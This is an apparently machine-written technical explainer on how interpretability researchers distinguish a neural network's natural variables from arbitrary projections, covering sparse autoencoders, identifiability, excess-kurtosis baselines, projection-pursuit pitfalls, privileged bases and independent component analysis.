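# Statistical signatures that distinguish a neural network's natural variables from arbitrary projections

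## Natural variables, arbitrary projections and what it means to identify one

A natural variable of a neural network is a quantity that the network represents and computes with as a unit. The concept is used in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. A network's internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers try to split it into meaningful parts, such as one for the language of the text and another for whether a quotation is still open. But there are endlessly many ways to split the list, and most of the resulting parts reflect only the analyst's choice of axes. Several methods therefore look for statistical signatures, which are patterns in a part's values that an arbitrary mixture would be unlikely to show, such as being zero on almost every input.

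### Activations, directions and projections

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token, every layer computes an activation f, a vector of d numbers, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to many thousands in large ones. A direction is a vector v of length one in the same d-dimensional space. The projection of f on v is the dot product v·f = v₁f₁ + … + v_d f_d, a single number for each token. A single neuron's value is the projection of f on a coordinate axis. Every other direction also has a projection, with its own spread and its own list of texts on which it peaks, so any direction can look meaningful.

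In some places the architecture singles out particular axes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron as the example. A simple nonlinear function acts on each neuron's value separately there, so rotating the axes would change the result. The residual stream is the running total that every layer of a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, reads from and adds to. No step in the stream acts on one axis at a time, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match leaves the network's computation essentially unchanged. On architectural grounds alone, there is no more reason to treat a neuron in the residual stream as a natural variable than a direction drawn at random.

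### Linear representation and superposition

Most methods start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is approximately a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the current value of one variable:

f ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_k a_k = Az

Each direction aᵢ is called an atom, and zᵢ is the value of the i-th variable on the current input. The atoms are the columns of the matrix A, called the dictionary. A decomposition is any rule that rewrites activations (or the network's weights) as a combination of parts. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an alternative to this hypothesis but still describes it as the prevailing framework.

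The linear representation hypothesis may cover all of a network or only part of it. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every concept is represented as a direction in activation space, from a weak version, in which some are. Two methods that work for many concepts support the weak version. Linear probes predict a property from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and steering adds a direction to the activations to change the output. The strong version faces counterexamples, including representations that spread over several interacting subspaces.

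In superposition, a network stores more variables than the activation has dimensions, along atoms that overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two variables in one dimension. Let z₁ and z₂ each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently, and let the activation be the single number f = z₁ − z₂. A decoder that takes the positive part of f as z₁ and the negative part as z₂ is wrong only when both variables are 1, which has probability p². This decoder explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each variable's variance, or 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder explains only half, however small p is. An analyst who relied on linear readouts alone would therefore conclude that the network had lost half of each variable's variance.

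Neurons that respond to several unrelated things prompted the idea of superposition, but they are weak evidence for it. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular atoms 45° away from the neuron axes makes both neurons respond to both variables, even though the atoms do not overlap. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

### Why a good fit does not choose the axes

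Suppose that f = Az holds exactly. Then for every invertible matrix R,

f = Az = (AR)(R⁻¹z).

The columns of AR are mixtures of the old atoms, and the entries of R⁻¹z are mixtures of the old values. For example, the activation (5, 1) has values 5 and 1 with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and values 3 and 2 with atoms (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both versions rebuild every activation equally well, so collecting more data does not help to choose between them.

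Superposition adds a second ambiguity. When there are more atoms than dimensions, some nonzero list of values n satisfies An = 0, so z and z + n produce the same activation, and z can't be recovered from A and the activation alone. For example, three atoms of equal length in a plane at 120° to one another sum to zero, so an input with all three variables on at equal strength produces the same activation as an input with none on.

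Choosing among dictionaries requires a further criterion, and the oldest is variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) computes the covariance matrix Σ of the activations and returns its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. If the atoms are perpendicular and their values are uncorrelated with different variances, those eigenvectors are the atoms. Superposition violates the first condition, because more than d atoms cannot all be perpendicular in d dimensions. PCA also never returns more than d directions.

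Whitening shows that means and covariances only partly identify a network's natural variables. It subtracts the mean μ and rescales, x = Σ^(−1/2)(f − μ), so that x has variance one in every direction and no correlations. Any rotation Q preserves these properties, because the covariance of Qx is QIQᵀ = I. For a dictionary of d atoms whose values are uncorrelated and scaled to unit variance, means and covariances therefore narrow R from any invertible matrix to a rotation or reflection, but no further. With d = 1,000, the matrix A has 1,000,000 entries, while the covariance matrix supplies 500,500 distinct numbers. The difference, 499,500, is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in 1,000 dimensions.

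If the values are Gaussian, their distribution contains no further information about the axes. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that the density of a whitened Gaussian depends only on the distance from the origin. Every rotation therefore leaves it unchanged. Statisticians have known this for decades as the factor-rotation problem. Non-Gaussian values do retain information about the axes, and independent component analysis (ICA) uses it.

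### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) settles the choice by sparsity, the preference for descriptions in which most values are zero. It is a small network that computes the values from an activation and then rebuilds the activation from them:

z(f) = ReLU(Uf + b),  f̂ = A z(f) + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets U, b, A and c, and the number of atoms k is usually several times d. The loss is the average, over a large sample of activations, of

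‖f − f̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_k|).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the values, with a weight λ that the analyst picks, and drives most of them to zero. Barez and colleagues explain that the atoms usually have to keep length one because training could otherwise halve every value and double every atom, which would lower the penalty without making the values any sparser.

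Unlike the reconstruction error, this penalty changes with R. When one variable is active alone with value 1, the penalty is 1. If two perpendicular atoms turned by 45° describe the same activation, each value has size 0.71 and the penalty rises to 1.41. Later designs replace the penalty with a fixed number of active atoms (TopK) or a learned threshold on each atom (JumpReLU), but they also select axes that describe each activation with few atoms. Whether those axes are the right ones depends partly on how "right" is defined.

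### Three meanings of "natural"

Interpretability researchers usually say "feature" where "variable" would suit this subject better, and "feature" is ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that it sometimes refers to an internal component, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Claims that a feature is natural, or true, mix at least three ideas.

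One sense of "natural" is that the variable generated the data. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden discrete concepts c produce both a context x and the token that follows it. They prove that next-token training then leads to f(x) ≈ A[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b, provided that the possible next tokens are varied enough, the text nearly determines the concepts, and some regularity conditions hold. Here f(x) is the model's final representation, which is approximately a linear mixture of log-probabilities, one for each combination of concepts, plus a constant. The theorem links activations to the process that produced the text, but A is unknown, so the problem of choosing axes remains.

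Another idea is that a natural variable is one that the network's later computation reads. Structure in the data can differ from structure in the computation, as several thought experiments show in *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay by Chughtai and Bushnaq of the research group Apollo Research. In one, a layer of ten neurons computes an approximation to x². The output weights read a single direction, and the other nine dimensions hold by-products of the calculation. Running PCA or an SAE on those neurons will probably miss that direction, because it is the output weights that distinguish it. In another, a layer stores blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four atoms does best with one atom per combination, since each input then needs one active atom, whereas separate atoms for colour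 and shape would need two. The sparsest description therefore doesn't match the variables that later layers read. Conversely, inputs may lie along an intricate curve that is visible in the activations but that no later step uses. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* observes that later layers can collapse a clean linear separation between two kinds of input, so even finding such a separation at one layer is inconclusive.

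The last idea, that people can name the variable, is the easiest to check and the least informative. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that a descriptive label doesn't necessarily capture a feature's actual role in the computation. The lack of a label doesn't count against a variable either, since a network may well use quantities that humans have no word for.

Strictly speaking, a natural variable is one that the network's later computation uses. The other two senses give clues about which variables qualify, because training rewards a network for tracking whatever shaped its data, and people have names for some of those factors.

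### Which evidence bears on which meaning

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The right-hand column below adds the sense of "natural" that each level can support.

| Level | What someone has to show | Sense it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the variable from the activation better than a predictor that ignores the activation | Generating or nameable, whichever supplied the labels |
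| 2. Accessibility | A stated class of decoder, such as linear ones, recovers the value to a set accuracy | The same |
| 3. Identification | Samples of activations suffice to recover the atoms, up to order, sign and scale | Generating |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves as before when the reconstruction replaces the activation | Read by later computation, for the dictionary as a whole |
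| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the variable moves behaviour through the claimed pathway | Read by later computation |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions that played no part in building it | Read by later computation |

A higher level does not necessarily include the lower ones. Level 4 is an example, because AR and R⁻¹z rebuild the same activation as A and z. The network therefore behaves identically with either pair, and no substitution test can distinguish the two sets of axes.

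Level 5 tests individual directions, but it can still mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) documents features that respond to intervention as a proposed algorithm requires, yet argues that they are unfaithful to the network's own reasoning. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a related point about refusal in *Position*. If a classifier can predict from an activation whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable at that layer. If editing the activation changes how often the model refuses, the edit has an effect under the test conditions. Neither result establishes that the direction is the mechanism of refusal. Joshi and colleagues assign the weakest class of evidence, association, to written descriptions that predict when an SAE atom will be active. Most feature naming rests on evidence of this kind.

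### Identifiability

A model of data is identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen and colleagues use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and prints heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is the same for μ = 1, σ = 1 as for μ = 2, σ = 2, and even infinitely many tosses would not be enough to tell the two settings apart.

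Some ambiguities in a dictionary are harmless. Renumbering the atoms, flipping the sign of an atom and its value, or doubling an atom and halving its value changes nothing of interest. These changes correspond to the matrices R with exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. Any other R blends variables. Researchers call a dictionary identifiable when their assumptions rule out the blending matrices and leave only the harmless ones. The weights of a neural network are never identifiable in the exact sense, because swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, as *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) notes. Researchers therefore ask whether the representations are identifiable instead.

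*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of identifiability. Statistical identifiability means that independent fits to the same data give the same result. To define it formally, choose a group H of transformations to ignore and a tolerance ε. The representation is nearly identifiable up to H if, for any two optimal fits f and f′, some h in H brings h(f′(x)) within ε of f(x) on essentially every input x. The strength of this guarantee depends on H. If H contains every invertible linear map, two runs share the same space, but every axis in it may differ. If H contains only rotations, reflections and shifts, the runs also share the same distances. Individual axes match across runs only when H is limited to changes of order and sign.

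In theory, models that predict the next token should agree up to a linear map at the last layer before the output. Nelson and colleagues measured the mismatch between two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The average mismatch, as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space, was 0.219 after the best reordering of axes, 0.150 after the best rigid motion and 0.131 after the best linear map. ICA, which needs no matched pairs of activations, reduced it to 0.202, a quarter of the way from the reordering to the rigid motion. In this one pair of small models, the axes clearly differed between runs.

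Structural identifiability requires the answer to equal the variables that generated the data, again up to H. It implies statistical identifiability, but the converse is false. For example, when the principal components have distinct variances, PCA returns the same directions on every run, up to sign, even if they have nothing to do with how the data arose. Structural identifiability also doesn't establish that the network uses the variables, since a network may carry a generating variable in its activations without any later layer using it.

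### The order of the tests

An analyst with a candidate direction, subspace or dictionary can work through nine checks. The first five need only recorded activations.

1. Compare the projection with projections on random directions, which tend towards a Gaussian shape.
2. Test whether the variable varies independently of the others.
3. Test whether its values are sparse enough to pin down a dictionary.
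4. Estimate its intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates it needs locally, since some variables fill a plane or a curve.
5. Look for clusters in its values.
6. Where variables depend on one another or mix nonlinearly, look for the extra information, such as interventions, that causal representation learning requires.
7. Test causal modularity: change the variable and see whether the other parts work as before.
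8. Refit from new random starting points and see whether the same variables return.
9. Repeat the analysis on random controls, which lack learned structure, and on synthetic data with planted variables, whose recovery the analyst can score.

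## Establishing what a random projection looks like

To judge a candidate direction, an analyst needs to know what an arbitrary one looks like. In high-dimensional data, an arbitrary projection usually has a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, even when none of the variables behind the data is Gaussian. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved this for most directions under certain conditions. Real activations sometimes violate those conditions, so the analyst also needs to measure a baseline from random projections of the activations themselves.

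### Why most projections look Gaussian

The conditions concern lengths and angles. Subtract the mean from the activations, rescale them so that the average squared coordinate is 1, and let f and f′ be the activations at two tokens drawn independently. As the number of dimensions d grows, the theorem requires

‖f‖²/d → 1 and f·f′/d → 0.

Activations must therefore have nearly equal lengths, and most pairs must be close to perpendicular. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) proved that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

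In the proof, the entries of the random direction v are d independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1/d, so its length is very close to one. For a fixed activation f, the projection v·f is a weighted sum of these numbers, so it is Gaussian, with variance ‖f‖²/d. The projections of two activations f and f′ have covariance f·f′/d. Under the two conditions, the projections of many tokens on one random v behave like nearly independent draws from a single Gaussian, so their histogram is a bell curve. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* gives versions of this result for a fixed number of points and dimensions.

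### Excess kurtosis

The usual measure of departure from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis. For a projection y with mean m, it is

κ(y) = E[(y − m)⁴] / (E[(y − m)²])² − 3.

A Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of 0. A variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has an excess kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, or about 95 when p = 0.01.

Mixing destroys the signal quickly. If independent variables zᵢ have variance one and the squares of the weights wᵢ add up to one, then

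κ(w₁z₁ + … + w_k z_k) = w₁⁴κ(z₁) + … + w_k⁴κ(z_k).

In an equal mixture of 100 variables that are each on 1% of the time, every weight is 0.1 and each variable has an excess kurtosis of about 95. The mixture's excess kurtosis is therefore 100 × 0.1⁴ × 95, or about 0.95. A random direction has uneven weights, which make its excess kurtosis somewhat higher on average. If the 100 variables lie along perpendicular atoms in 100 dimensions, the average over random directions is about 2.8. With 4,096 variables in 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.07.

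However, a candidate direction can score well without being exactly right. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) derives how excess kurtosis falls when a direction mixes a signal with independent Gaussian noise. If the two have equal variance, a direction at angle θ from the signal keeps a fraction cos⁴θ of the signal's excess kurtosis. For a signal with excess kurtosis 95, that leaves 53 at 30° and 24 at 45°. Both values would stand out against a Gaussian baseline, so a high score is weak evidence about the precise direction.

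Excess kurtosis can also miss natural variables. A binary variable that is on about 21% of the time has an excess kurtosis of zero, the same as a Gaussian, and one that is on half the time has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. An analyst who looks only for large positive values will miss both. No test for non-Gaussianity can detect a natural variable that happens to be Gaussian.

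### When the baseline is not zero

Dümbgen and Zerial show that when activations are nearly perpendicular but differ in length, a typical projection looks like a mixture of Gaussians, with one variance for each length. Its excess kurtosis is 3 Var(‖f‖²)/(E‖f‖²)². If 1% of tokens have activations ten times as long as the rest, a random direction has an excess kurtosis of 73.5, not far below the 95 of a rare variable.

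Sparse activations produce a milder version of the same effect. In one of Dümbgen and Zerial's examples, each coordinate is usually zero and occasionally takes a fixed large value, with λ coordinates active on average. The squared length follows a Poisson distribution, and the formula gives a typical projection an excess kurtosis of 3/λ, so the baseline is only 0.15 when λ = 20.

The theorem also fails when a single coordinate holds a sizeable share of the total variance, because that coordinate affects every projection. For example, a network might have 4,096 coordinates with standard deviation 1, one of which jumps to 1,000 at the first token of every 1,024-token text. A random direction typically gives that coordinate a weight of 1/64, so its projection jumps by about 16 standard deviations at each first token. The projection's excess kurtosis is about 38, even though no rare concept is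 involved.

### How many directions and how many tokens

The baseline should come from random directions applied to the same tokens as the candidate. Dividing a vector of d Gaussian numbers by its Euclidean norm gives one such direction. With m random directions, the smallest p-value a rank comparison can give is 1/(m + 1), so 1,000 directions are enough to place a single candidate in the top 0.1%. Screening a whole dictionary requires a stricter threshold and many more random directions to estimate it, because about 16 of 16,384 arbitrary atoms would land in the top 0.1% by chance.

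The comparison is also worth running on both raw and whitened activations. If a few principal components hold most of the variance, almost every random projection of the raw activations mainly reflects those components. Whitening prevents this by giving every component equal variance, but it can also amplify directions that contain little except noise.

The sampling error depends on the number of tokens. For n independent Gaussian values, the standard error of excess kurtosis is about √(24/n), or 0.049 for 10,000 tokens and 0.005 for a million. The error is much larger for a rare variable. Among 10,000 tokens, a variable that is on 1% of the time is active about 100 times, and the standard error of its excess kurtosis is about 10. Neighbouring tokens are also correlated, so 10,000 tokens from ten documents contain much less information than 10,000 from separate documents. Resampling whole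 documents accounts for this correlation and gives a more accurate estimate of the error.

A single token can dominate an estimate of excess kurtosis. If a projection is zero on all but one of n tokens, its excess kurtosis is about n − 5, or 9,995 for a sample of 10,000. Recomputing the statistic without the few largest values, or on another set of documents, helps identify such cases.

### Searching creates false structure

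All of this assumes that the analyst chose the candidate without looking for an extreme score, but many methods do look for one. Projection pursuit searches for the direction whose projection departs most from a Gaussian, and ICA often does something similar for many directions at once.

Searching over directions increases the sampling error an analyst must allow for. Dümbgen and Zerial compare a projection's distribution in a sample of size n with its distribution in the whole population. For a direction chosen in advance, the gap is of order 1/√n. For the worst direction in d dimensions, their bound is of order √(d/n), which is 64 times larger when d = 4,096. Reducing that bound to the size of the gap for a single direction would take 4,096 times as many tokens.

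Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, worked out how bad this can get on pure Gaussian noise, in which there is nothing to find. The answer depends on the ratio d/n as both numbers grow:

- If d/n tends to zero, all projections look Gaussian.
- If d/n tends to a positive constant, some directions look non-Gaussian, though not every shape is possible.
- If d/n tends to infinity, some direction approximates any distribution whatever.

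*Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found* (Montanari and Zhou, 2024) covers the middle case, in which a random projection is still Gaussian but exceptional ones are not. It examines which exceptional projections efficient algorithms can find, since a false pattern does no harm if no practical search would find it.

The extreme case follows from linear algebra. A direction has d coordinates, and fixing the projection at each of n tokens imposes n equations. When d is at least n, these equations generally have a solution, so an analyst can find a direction that gives half the tokens the value +1 and the other half −1. Grozavescu and Girolami prove that such a direction is certain to exist when n is even and the noise has at least n − 1 dimensions. Its sample excess kurtosis is exactly −2, although its true excess kurtosis is 0 and it is perpendicular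 to the real signal. The same algebra yields directions that are active on only one token and have very large positive excess kurtosis. False minima appear with far fewer than n dimensions and deepen as the search covers more dimensions.

The risk that a search over projections finds spurious structure depends on the ratio of dimensions to samples. A million tokens at 4,096 dimensions give a ratio of 0.004, which is fairly safe. Using only the last token of each of 500 prompts raises the ratio to about 8, and a search can then produce almost any shape.

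Fresh tokens reveal a false discovery, because its excess kurtosis drops back to the baseline. But as Grozavescu and Girolami stress, splitting the sample does not repair the failure, since the search has still not found the real direction. Using more tokens helps, and so does searching fewer dimensions. In their theory, a sample of order d_search/κ² is sufficient, up to logarithmic and other factors, where d_search is the number of dimensions searched and κ is the true excess kurtosis. In their experiments, extra dimensions hindered recovery more than the leading term of the theory predicts. Going from 2 to 32 dimensions raised the weakest recoverable signal by a factor of about 2.5 on the fitted curve, against a predicted 1.4. Restricting the search to projections that involve only a few of the original coordinates also helps, because Bickel and colleagues found that these all look Gaussian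 in the limit, so noise is unlikely to be mistaken for structure. This restriction is useful only if the network's variables line up with a few coordinates, and researchers long saw no reason to expect that in the residual stream.

### The privileged-basis experiments

A basis is privileged if something makes its axes special. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why a few residual-stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the network stored its variables along arbitrary directions, each large value should spread over many coordinates.

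They first reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded an absolute value of 6 somewhere in a test batch. To avoid relying on a threshold, they then computed the kurtosis of the 1,280 numbers in each token's activation and averaged it over many tokens. They used ordinary kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian. If every variable lies along a random direction, its contributions to the coordinates are Gaussian, and so is the sum of all the contributions. The measured values were far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations.

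Layer normalisation was one suspected cause of the heavy-tailed activations, since it subtracts the mean across coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. A model trained with a version that does neither performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

Rounding errors were another possible cause, because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. Elhage and colleagues rotated all the weights of the modified model that read from or wrote to the residual stream, and the test loss barely changed from about 3.02. They then trained two new models with fixed rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and reversed it when writing. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write used a different rotation. Both models trained about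 as well as the original, and the kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3 in both.

The most informative measurement came just after the rotation, in the coordinates that the layers compute in. There, the shared-rotation model was about as heavy-tailed as the original, while the independent-rotations model had only small tails. So outliers appeared where many layers computed in the same coordinates, and a single layer on its own could produce only a weak effect.

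That left Adam, the optimiser that sets the size of each weight change during training. Adam divides the running average of each weight's gradient by the typical size of that gradient. If the gradient on two weights is (1, 0.1), the first step is proportional to (1, 1). If we describe the same weights in axes turned by 45°, the first step corresponds to (1.41, 0) in the original axes, a different direction. The steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) don't depend on the choice of axes, because they follow the gradient. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam by elimination but said they had not conclusively established its role.

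### Adam against SGD

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested the suspicion in *From Attention to Activation*, using models of about 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before Adam's calculation and rotates the resulting step back. Most of their runs used softmax-1, a modified attention formula that lets an attention head attend to nothing. The table gives kurtosis across coordinates, which is again 3 for a Gaussian.

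| Optimiser | Attention | Scale in normalisation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | softmax-1 | one for all coordinates | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | softmax-1 | one for all coordinates | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | softmax-1 | one for all coordinates | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | softmax-1 | one for all coordinates | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | one for all coordinates | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary softmax | one for all coordinates | 323.0 |
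| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | one per coordinate | 380.9 |

The first five rows support the claim that Adam causes outliers, even though the SGD models trained for eight times as long. RMSProp, which also rescales each weight's update separately, gives high values too. The last two rows show that Adam is not the only cause, since outliers return under OrthoAdam when the model uses ordinary attention or a separate scale for each coordinate. Kaul and colleagues ran SGD only with both modifications, so we can't tell from their comparison what SGD does in an ordinary transformer.

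Architecture also matters in other experiments. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found outliers with every type of normalisation they tried, and peak values were more than four orders of magnitude above those of the untrained network. Removing the normalisation layers, with other changes to keep training stable, greatly reduced the outliers even though the optimiser was still a form of Adam. They also found that large learning rates in Adam-type optimisers matter.

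Large models can be trained without the outliers. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser, Muon, and other changes. Its excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. But Adam does benefit from the standard axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024) report that randomly rotating the whole weight space slowed GPT-2's training with Adam by 16%.

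### Across coordinates or across tokens

In these experiments, Elhage and colleagues compute kurtosis across the coordinates of each token's activation vector, which tests whether the coordinate system is special. The kurtosis of a candidate direction is instead computed across tokens, using each token's projection onto that direction, and tests whether that one direction is unusual.

Excess kurtosis can be high across coordinates and near zero across tokens, or the reverse. Suppose that one of 1,000 coordinates equals 50 plus Gaussian noise at every token, while the others are Gaussian noise around zero. The excess kurtosis across coordinates is about 500, but the outlying coordinate has an excess kurtosis of zero across tokens, because it is Gaussian around a constant mean. Conversely, a variable that is on 1% of the time may have an excess kurtosis of 95 across tokens, while each token's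 row still looks Gaussian, if the variable's atom is spread evenly over many coordinates.

Kaul and colleagues measure the kurtosis of rows and do not subtract 3. He and colleagues compute each coordinate's root-mean-square size over many inputs, then measure how unequal those sizes are on a scale from 1 to d. So neither set of figures can serve as a baseline for a projection across tokens.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes coordinates that are large on every input from spikes at particular tokens. It measures the first kind by γ, the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. When γ is high, a randomly initialised SAE atom that points against the mean never activates and one that points along it always does, whatever the input. In the paper's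 tests on the protein model AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean reduced the share of atoms that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. In a model with high γ, even an atom's rare activation may therefore reflect the large mean rather than a rare variable.

A repeatable departure from Gaussianity can therefore come from the optimiser, a constant offset or a spike at the first token. Kaul and colleagues noticed that the same coordinates were outliers whatever the input, and suggested that they correspond to nothing meaningful in the text. A sensible precaution is to subtract the mean, remove first tokens and the few largest coordinates, and then check whether the candidate is still less Gaussian than random directions treated the same way.

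Individual coordinates are slightly better candidates for natural variables than random directions, but the advantage is much smaller than the huge kurtosis values might suggest. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the coordinates of 12 language models with random rotations of them. They matched each coordinate of one model to the best-correlated coordinate in another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. It averaged 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation, a small difference (0.021) that appeared in all 12 pairs. The original axes also matched human brain responses and linguistic properties slightly better than rotated ones did. An optimised rotation did better still.

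### How top examples made random directions look meaningful

For years, researchers often judged a neuron by the inputs on which its value was highest. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers and added random directions as a comparison. The images with the largest projections on a random direction shared recognisable properties and looked about as coherent as the top images for single neurons. They concluded that meaning in the later layers lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units.

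*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem in BERT, an early transformer language model. The sentences that activated one of its neurons most strongly often suggested a single clear concept, but the top sentences from another collection of texts suggested a different one. Random directions produced the same illusion. The researchers traced it partly to similar sentences having activations that lie close together, so the sentences furthest along a direction resemble one another, and partly to each collection covering only a narrow range of possible sentences.

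The examples with the highest values also describe very little of a projection. If a projection is Gaussian over a million tokens, the ten highest values all lie more than about four standard deviations above the mean and account for roughly 0.02% of the variance. Someone who names a direction from those ten tokens has no evidence about the other 999,990. A fairer test draws examples from the whole range of values, mixes the candidate's examples with those of random directions, hides which is which, and repeats this on a second collection of texts.

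## Testing for independence

A strongly non-Gaussian projection can still mix several variables. Independent component analysis (ICA) therefore searches for a whole set of directions whose projections vary independently of one another. Under certain assumptions, only one set of directions has this property, so finding it identifies the rotation that whitening leaves undetermined.

Two variables are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other. Their joint density is then the product p(y₁, y₂) = p₁(y₁)p₂(y₂), and E[g(y₁)h(y₂)] = E[g(y₁)]E[h(y₂)] for any functions g and h. Zero correlation is a weaker condition. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) shows this with the four equally likely points (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The two coordinates are uncorrelated, but whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero. E[y₁²y₂²] is therefore 0, while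 independence would require it to equal E[y₁²]E[y₂²] = 1/4.

ICA assumes that f = Az after the mean is subtracted, that there are as many variables as dimensions, and that the values zᵢ are independent. In the textbook example, two people talk in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, and ICA recovers the voices from the recordings alone. In a language model, the coordinates of the activation correspond to the microphones, and the natural variables correspond to the voices.

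### Comon's theorem

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) shows that if an invertible matrix A mixes independent variables, at most one of which is Gaussian, then any linear map of the mixtures that yields independent outputs recovers the original variables, up to order, sign and scale.

To see why, suppose we whiten the activations, which leaves x = Qz, where Q is an unknown rotation or reflection and each zᵢ has variance one. If another rotation W also gives independent outputs y = Wx, then y = Bz, where B = WQ is again a rotation or reflection. The theorem holds if each column of B has exactly one nonzero entry.

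The main step uses a result that Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich proved separately in 1953. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian. So if column i of B had two nonzero entries, zᵢ would contribute to two independent outputs and so be Gaussian. Since at most one variable is Gaussian, at least d − 1 columns have a single nonzero entry. The columns of B are perpendicular, so the remaining column also has only one nonzero entry.

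*Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited* (Theis, 2004) gives a more direct proof based on second derivatives. When variables are independent, the log of their joint density is a sum of one-variable functions, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal at every point. A rotation that blends z₁ and z₂ keeps the matrix diagonal only if the two second derivatives are equal everywhere. But one depends only on z₁ and the other only on z₂, so both must be constant, and a density whose log has a constant second derivative is Gaussian.

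### Two variables in a plane

Let z₁ and z₂ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently. The projection at angle θ is z₁cos θ + z₂sin θ, and its excess kurtosis is −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This equals −2 at 0° and 90°, −1.5 at 22.5° and −1 at 45°. The original axes are therefore the least Gaussian directions in the plane.

At 45° the projection is −1.41, 0 or 1.41, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The perpendicular projection has the same distribution, but it is nonzero exactly when the first is zero. Together they form Hyvärinen and Oja's four-point pattern, enlarged by √2. The two projections are uncorrelated, but their squares have a correlation of −1.

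If z₁ and z₂ are Gaussian instead, the excess kurtosis is 0 at every angle and the two perpendicular projections are always independent, so the axes cannot be identified from the data.

### The FastICA procedure

In both of these examples the least Gaussian axes are also the most independent ones, and Hyvärinen and Oja explain why this holds generally. Mutual information, I(y) = ΣH(yᵢ) − H(y), where H is entropy, is zero only when the outputs are independent. For uncorrelated outputs of variance one,

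I(y) = C − ΣJ(yᵢ).

Here J(yᵢ) is the negentropy of yᵢ, which is how much lower its entropy is than that of a Gaussian with the same variance, and C is the same for every rotation. The rotation with the largest total negentropy therefore leaves the least dependence among the yᵢ.

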